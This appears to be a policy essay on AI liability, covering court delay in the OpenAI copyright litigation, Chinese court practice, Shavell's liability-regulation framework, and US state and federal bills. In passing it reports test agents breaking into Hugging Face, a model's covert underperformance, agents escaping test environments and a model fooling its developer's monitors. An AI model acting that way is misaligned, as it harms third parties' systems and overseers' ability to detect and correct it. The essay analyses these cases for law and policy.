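*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported in March that Stein had moved the deadline for the last written arguments on fair use from 16 October to 6 November, with no date for a hearing.

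The two sides asked for rulings without trial on 4 September 2026, but they hardly agree on what the case is about. OpenAI counts 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000, while the publishers count 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November Judge Stein allowed 56 briefs from outsiders, including film-makers, librarians and a former senator. In mid-November, nearly three years after the *Times* sued, he had still not ruled on fair use.

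Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, used the case as his main example in May. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that courts are too slow for AI and that their delay affects who wins. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The big legal questions, such as whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, were obvious by early 2023.
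2. Courts have still not settled them, although copyright owners have filed 105 suits against AI companies by one count.
3. Meanwhile companies have invested enormous sums on the assumption that they will win.
4. These questions are close enough for a judge to write a plausible opinion either way.
5. A judge with that much choice will hesitate to wreck an industry on which the economy has come to depend.

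Delay has therefore favoured whatever the industry has already built. In the first months of 2026, the *Times* docket (the court's numbered list of filings and orders) grew from entry 1,082, a letter about Microsoft's logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about questioning an expert witness. In the first three months of the year, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled to nearly $20 billion.

The docket numbers are weak evidence of delay, and the lack of a ruling is better evidence. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) was entry 1,496 on the same docket, and the joint docket had passed 2,460 entries by November, but a busy docket can also mean that the judge is making the parties hand over evidence. The publishers themselves asked for many of the logs.

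Events since May support the claim about loaded dice. In a brief supporting OpenAI, the United States (2026) warned that a mistaken view of fair use would hold back scientific progress. One of its examples was an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry. The disproof came long after the *Times* sued, so a judge in early 2024 could not have weighed it.

The older case of *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* also fits the argument. A federal judge in Delaware rejected ROSS's fair use defence in February 2025, but the small legal research company had already closed, so very little depended on the ruling. The judge may have rejected the defence simply because ROSS had copied a competitor's material to build a competing product.

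Wilf-Townsend adds that delay does not always favour AI companies. A hospital that does not know who will pay for a chatbot's mistakes may not use one. He also hopes that training turns out to be fair use, so he is not complaining about a result he dislikes. His argument is weaker outside copyright. Character.AI and OpenAI announced protections for teenagers within days of the first suits, so a slow court can still change a company's conduct if it fears the eventual verdict.

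### The case for letting courts go slowly

Jamison and Chelle defend gradual rule-making by courts, though they admit it has drawbacks. A judge decides one dispute on its facts, and later judges can extend the rule, narrow it or drop it as the technology changes. A legislature has to guess what the technology will look like and may fix a wrong guess in law. For example, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and legislators had to add them.

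The SPC took a similar view of the two copyright questions it left open. According to Jiang, its drafters plan to guide lower courts at first through reference cases and answers to judges' questions, and to write a formal rule only after more experience. This is sensible for a question such as who owns an AI-generated picture, since an early mistake will do limited damage and courts will have plenty of new cases in which to correct it.

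Gradual rule-making works only if courts get a steady supply of similar cases and decide them. Settlements reduce that supply. With frontier AI risks, courts may have very few cases to learn from, and a single mistake might be catastrophic. The strongest argument for going slowly is therefore weakest for these risks, which are the ones that worry people most.

### How fast Chinese courts decide

China's Civil Procedure Law gives a court six months to decide an ordinary civil case at first instance and three months under the simplified procedure. Courts can extend both periods, and foreign-related cases have no fixed limit. An appeal against a judgment should normally take another three months.

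The AI cases with known dates roughly fit these limits. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim over the invented campus about half a year after the chatbot's error. In one of the typical cases published by the Beijing Internet Court, a blogger used someone's AI-generated picture without permission on 2 March 2023. The court ruled that November, less than nine months later.

Two cases are too few to show how long AI disputes usually take, and no official average appears to exist. The SPC's annual report gives only case volumes. Courts took on 37.49 million cases in 2025 and closed about 97% as many. The World Bank's last *Doing Business* report (2020) estimated that filing, trying and enforcing a standard commercial claim took 496 days in China and 444 in the United States. The World Bank later dropped the series after finding irregularities in some of its data, including China's,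 but the estimate is still a reason not to assume that Chinese courts are always faster.

A quick judgment also does not settle the law quickly. The Beijing court held in 2023 that copyright protected the AI-generated picture, but nearly three years later the SPC still could not agree on the question. Although the person who made the picture got an answer within the year, China has been about as slow as Judge Stein's court to settle the law.

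Even six months is too long for some victims. Cheng writes that a person shown in a fake sexual video needs an order that works immediately much more than a judgment in half a year.

### Can courts reach frontier risks at all?

The table of five cases suggests a pessimistic argument about the most dangerous systems:

1. Courts act only on cases that someone brings.
2. A case can succeed only if the harm has all five features.
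3. Frontier risks lack at least some of these features.
4. Therefore, courts cannot reach frontier risks.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so any reply has to attack one of them.

American and European courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, and the EU's Court of Justice usually needs a question from a national judge. China is a partial exception because its Supreme People's Court wrote 24 provisions on AI without a dispute in front of it. It could write another on agents that escape a test environment before any Chinese agent does so. It would still need a statute to base the provision on, and a lower court would need a case in which to apply it.

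Government suits best show that a case does not need all five features. In *California v. OpenAI*, the state can ask for an injunction without an identifiable victim or a measurable loss, and its attorney general has a public duty to sue rather than a financial reason. A government must still trace the danger to what the defendant did and produce evidence of it, and these are the two features every case needs. No judge has yet ruled on whether California's theory works against an AI developer.

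Near misses weaken the claim that frontier risks lack these features. A future attack on a power grid has no victim today, but the break-in at Hugging Face had one, and an agent escaping its test environment could lead to either. A court that ordered better isolation after the break-in would also reduce the risk of the larger attack. However, this works only for dangers that first appear in a small and visible form. It would not help with a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

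Attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they sue, which can make evidence available earlier than a lawsuit would. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents but gave little in response to subpoenas, so the power has limits. Subpoenas also can't produce information the company doesn't have. If a model has fooled its developer's monitors, the developer can truthfully answer that it has found nothing.

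Courts can act on a frontier risk once an incident, admission or investigation has revealed it, but they have no way to find one that the developer has missed.

### Shavell's four conditions

Economists have a standard way to decide whether lawsuits or safety regulation will control a risk better. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four conditions that matter:

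- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether those who cause harm can pay for all of it
- whether they are likely to face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Liability works well when companies know more about the risks than officials do, can pay for the harm, and expect to be sued. Most chatbot injuries come close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI knows far more than any official about how ChatGPT responds to teenagers, it can afford to compensate a family, and families do sue. Liability is also cheaper to administer where accidents are rare, because courts handle only the cases that arise, while inspectors have to check every company.

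A company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe because the loss may exceed everything it owns. If it concealed its conduct, it is also unlikely to be sued. Shavell gives three reasons why people who cause harm escape suit: the harm is spread thinly over many victims, it takes years to appear, or nobody can tell who caused it. All three could apply to model deception.

Suppose a type of concealed misconduct does $100 million of harm each time. The developer notices 30% of incidents, half of those become public, and one in five of the public ones leads to a successful claim for the full loss. The chance of paying is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%, so the developer expects to pay $3 million per incident. It would therefore lose money on a safeguard that costs $10 million per incident avoided, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 million of harm each time.

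Companies normally understand their own risks better than regulators do, which favours liability, but this advantage is smaller for the most capable AI models. Even OpenAI could not fully explain GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance. An official with only one company's data would probably have done no better, but an authority that collected incident reports from every large developer might notice a pattern that no single developer could see. The cost of regulation is also a weaker objection than usual, because only a few companies train these models.

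These conditions explain why the narrower argument holds for concealed conduct and not for chatbot injuries, but they do not show that regulation should replace lawsuits. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little about particular risks, so their rules will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability gives companies too little incentive to take care when they may escape suit or be unable to pay. In the model, regulators can set a lower standard than they would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to do more.

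The two can also strengthen each other. Suppose a rule in the example requires developers to audit their agents' logs and report what they find. If they then notice 60% of incidents and report all of them, the chance of paying rises to 12% and the expected payment to $12 million, even if courts and lawyers are no better than before. The $10 million safeguard would then be worth buying.

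## How legislatures adopt or replace court-made rules

A judge could order OpenAI to audit its agents' logs, but only a legislature, or an agency acting under a statute, can require every developer to do so. Courts have often made some rules before legislators take up AI. Legislators can then write a court-made rule into statute, extend it to cases the courts could not reach, cap companies' liability under it, or replace it.

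| Response | Effect on people who sue | AI example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write into statute | They no longer have to win the point in each case | California's AB 316, which bars the excuse that an AI system acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Extend | They can sue, or prosecutors can bring charges, where courts would have refused | The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US Senate proposal on hacking by agents | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
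| Cap | They recover less, or only in some cases | Illinois's SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability for some very large disasters | Apparently not passed |
| Displace | They lose the claim, or the state law behind it | A ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the US House passed in May 2025 | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |

### California's statutes of October 2025

Under AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The tribunal in British Columbia had already rejected a similar excuse from Air Canada, and under the statute California's judges do not need to consider it case by case. The statute leaves other defences open. OpenAI could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that its models attacked Hugging Face autonomously, but it could still argue that nobody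 could have foreseen the attack.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Among other things, a company that operates one must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
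- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- report to the state each year, from July 2027, how often it referred users to crisis services

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and recover their lawyers' fees. This makes small cases worth bringing, which ordinary tort law does not do.

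No court had decided how careful a chatbot company must be, so SB 243 had no judgment to follow. It resembles what Character.AI did after Megan Garcia sued, but it requires a break reminder only every three hours, whereas the company had promised one after one hour. However, the statute also binds companies that nobody has sued.

California's legislators also passed AB 1064, which went further than SB 243. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's office, 2025). Newsom vetoed it. AB 1064 would have held companies responsible for what their chatbots could do, whereas companies can satisfy most of SB 243 by following a procedure.

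SB 243 expressly leaves companies' other legal duties in place. A family can still argue that a chatbot was defective even though it complied with the statute, and a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more.

The AI LEAD Act would write Judge Conway's view of Character.AI into federal law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*) and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would also cover companies that deploy AI built by others and require foreign providers to register an agent. Under the bill,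 Adam Raine's parents would not need to persuade a judge that ChatGPT is a product, but they would still have to prove a defect and its link to their son's death.

### Florida's proposal on chatbots and crime

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed making companies criminally liable when their chatbots take part in crimes. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the law could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system, including one with practical control over the system's training or safety settings. A convicted company could face fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that a court might also suspend the company's business and that the law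 might extend to social media companies.

Uthmeier's office did not publish a full text or specify what a company would have to know or intend, and the scope of the law depends on that. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) describes an "aid or abet" standard. Under existing Florida law, someone who aids a crime must intend that it happen. Uthmeier says that the man accused of the Florida State University shooting asked ChatGPT about guns and about when the campus would be busy. The new law would add almost nothing if prosecutors had to show that somebody at OpenAI wanted him to succeed. If they had to show only that the answers helped him, OpenAI could be guilty of a crime for telling him when the student union was busiest, even if nobody at the company intended harm.

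A recklessness standard would avoid both results. It would cover a company that knew its chatbot often helped people plan shootings and did little about it. Legislators have time to add that standard, since Uthmeier wants them to pass the law in the session that starts in March 2027, and nobody appears to have filed a bill yet.

### The Senate bill on rogue agents

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want Congress to deal with the intent requirement in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is hard to meet when an AI agent does the hacking. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the statute. The fullest account is 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, which lists separate tests for two groups:

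- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

Both groups could face criminal charges as well as civil suits, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

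The developer test is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low threshold for a crime. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a version with a higher threshold, in which developers are liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The difference could decide a case like the Medicare one. OpenAI probably should have known that its research agent could break into a website, but it may not have been reckless, which requires consciously ignoring the risk.

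The Hugging Face break-in fits either version better. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face. Prosecutors are unlikely to find a person who intended the break-in. But OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to. A court would only have to decide whether the company's precautions were good enough.

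The bill is not law, and sources differ on whether it has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, writes of plans to introduce it. According to Hawley's own press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators "announced" the legislation.

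At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, Hawley summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, that is strict liability, which goes further than his bill. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress for strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, and the White House had just chosen a voluntary accord.

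Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help people who never chose to use the product, such as a stranger whose files a test agent deletes. None of these proposals would help much with a model that deceives only its developer, because no outsider has yet suffered damage.

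### Limits on liability

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, would protect a developer from liability when its model contributes to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports, and it would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Under the Illinois bill, a merely careless developer would pay for one death but might pay nothing for a thousand. This is backwards, because fear of damages is already too weak to deter a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Supporters can say that unlimited liability makes AI uninsurable and that published reports help regulators. But Congress handled the insurance problem better for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what plant operators owe after an accident, but unlike the Illinois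 bill, it has a shared fund for victims, which now exceeds $16 billion. Operators must contribute to the fund and buy insurance.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, is narrower. It would shield developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor, relies on their AI and makes a mistake, provided the developers disclose how the system works and where it fails. A patient could still sue the doctor. This is reasonable if the doctor can check the dose the AI recommends, but less so if the developer markets the system as more accurate than doctors.

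### How federal law can remove state tort claims

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. This can include state tort law, most of which is common law, meaning rules developed by judges rather than set out in statutes. Whether a federal statute pre-empts tort law depends on the words Congress chooses, as three Supreme Court cases show.

1. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard. Federal law barred states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat safety. The Court held that these words did not cover common-law claims, so her husband could sue.
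2. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart operation. Federal law barred states from adding any "requirement" to those for approved medical devices. The Court held that a tort verdict imposes a requirement, because it tells the manufacturer that its design was not good enough. The patient lost the right to sue over the design.
3. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The federal statute expressly preserved common-law liability, but safety regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between different restraints. The Court held that a verdict requiring airbags would conflict with that choice.

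Suppose Congress required chatbots to show suicidal users a hotline number and barred states from adding any "requirement" on the subject. A family could no longer argue that the chatbot should also have stopped urging their child to stay in the conversation. If Congress barred only additional state "laws or regulations", the family could probably still sue, but California's SB 243 would be at risk of being preempted.

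The main federal proposals and actions differ on this point.

| Proposal or action | Does it spare common-law suits? |
|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules (House version, 2025) | Mostly. It allowed general laws that treat AI like comparable systems |
| President Trump's executive order of December 2025 | Yes. It directs federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws but does not change tort law |
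| White House recommendations to Congress (March 2026) | In part. States could not penalise developers for other people's crimes committed with their models |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, unless they conflict with the act. States could also give more protection |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Unclear until Anthropic rewrites the clause |

The House ban would have blocked SB 243 and AB 316, which apply specifically to AI, but probably not an ordinary negligence suit like the Raines'. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a new attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, and Congress passed the bill without it.

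Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues that the executive order does not give companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card". That is correct, because a president cannot abolish a state's tort law by executive order. Congress can, however, and it might endanger suits like those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting if it enacted the White House's recommendation on penalties for other people's crimes. The effect would depend largely on whether a court counts damages as a penalty.

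On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new version should state expressly whether it preserves common-law claims, because *Sprietsma* and *Riegel* show that a statute's choice of a single noun can affect whether those claims survive.

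Even that might not protect every suit. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. If that became law, OpenAI could cite *Geier* and argue that Congress had deliberately chosen a high threshold, which California's nuisance suit would undermine. California could answer that it wants safer testing and is not trying to block a model. It would have the better argument as long as the order it requested concerned test environments.

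### Chinese court guidance as a forerunner of statute

In China, national legislation has often followed rules that the Supreme People's Court (SPC) wrote first. The notice rule in provision 7 of the SPC Opinions, for example, began with the court itself. In December 2000, the SPC issued a judicial interpretation on online copyright that made an internet company liable if it failed to act after a copyright owner sent a warning with solid evidence. The legislature put a broader notice rule into the Tort Liability Law of 2009, then expanded it in the Civil Code of 2020.

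Privacy followed a similar path. An SPC interpretation of 2001 allowed compensation for the distress that some invasions of privacy cause, eight years before the Tort Liability Law listed privacy as a right. The SPC issued its rules on facial recognition in July 2021, only about three weeks before the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August. The law was nearly finished by then, so the court was probably working alongside the legislators rather than ahead of them.

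These were all judicial interpretations, which rank above the SPC Opinions, but legislators could borrow from the Opinions just as easily, or replace them. When the Civil Code took effect in January 2021, the SPC repealed 116 interpretations and related documents and revised another 111.

If the planning agency's promise of November 2026 to speed up AI legislation leads to a new law, that law might adopt the Opinions' notice rule and answer the two copyright questions that the SPC left open. It might also presume fault for medical or other high-risk AI. Provision 3 already allows for that, so the SPC would not have to amend the provision. The agency also plans safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, November 2026). Judges could use such standards to decide how much care a developer should have taken.

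None of this is certain to happen soon. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from its 2025 plan. An economic planning agency may also care more about industrial policy than about who compensates a patient. If the law includes little on civil liability, the Opinions will remain the main guidance for judges.

### Do early rulings speed up legislation or delay it?

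People who want courts to go first argue that lawsuits give legislators facts and tested ideas, and their best example is car safety. By 1965 General Motors faced more than 100 suits over the Chevrolet Corvair, a car that could go out of control in a turn. The company won some and settled others, but the lawyer Ralph Nader used evidence from them in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and Congress passed the first national car safety law in 1966. The law created federal standards and preserved common-law suits.

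The opposing view is that courts let legislators avoid a difficult vote, because victims already seem to have a remedy. Asbestos is the strongest example. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for not warning insulation workers about the dust. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) estimates that about 730,000 people had made claims by 2002, at a cost of $70 billion, and that claimants kept only about 42% of the money. The Supreme Court asked for national legislation in 1999, but a bill for a $140 billion compensation fund failed in the Senate in 2006, after many manufacturers had gone bankrupt.

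Chatbot litigation could face the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that bidding for a licence to its technology starts at $20 million. Families with unsettled claims will have to compete with the company's other creditors, while the technology may go to a new owner.

The lawsuits may not have caused the delay in asbestos legislation. Manufacturers, insurers, unions and lawyers disagreed about who should pay into the fund, and they might have disagreed just as much without *Borel*. A fast legislative response is also not always a good one. In May 1995 a New York trial judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 within nine months, largely to reverse that ruling. It acted before any appeals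 court had considered the problem, and Americans still disagree about the law 30 years later.

The record on AI so far supports the view that lawsuits help prompt legislation. SB 243 became law within a year of Garcia's suit, and the Raines testified in the Senate three weeks after they sued. Neither family needed a judgment to get legislators' attention. But Congress has still not passed a law on chatbots and children, so the suits have influenced California much more than the federal government.

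Courts have hardly had time to influence anyone on AI agents. The day before Hawley's hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Ohm told the senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, but he told Liu that he expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a statute. These views are compatible because Hugging Face can already sue under the common law, while a statute would set out what future developers must do before they start a test.
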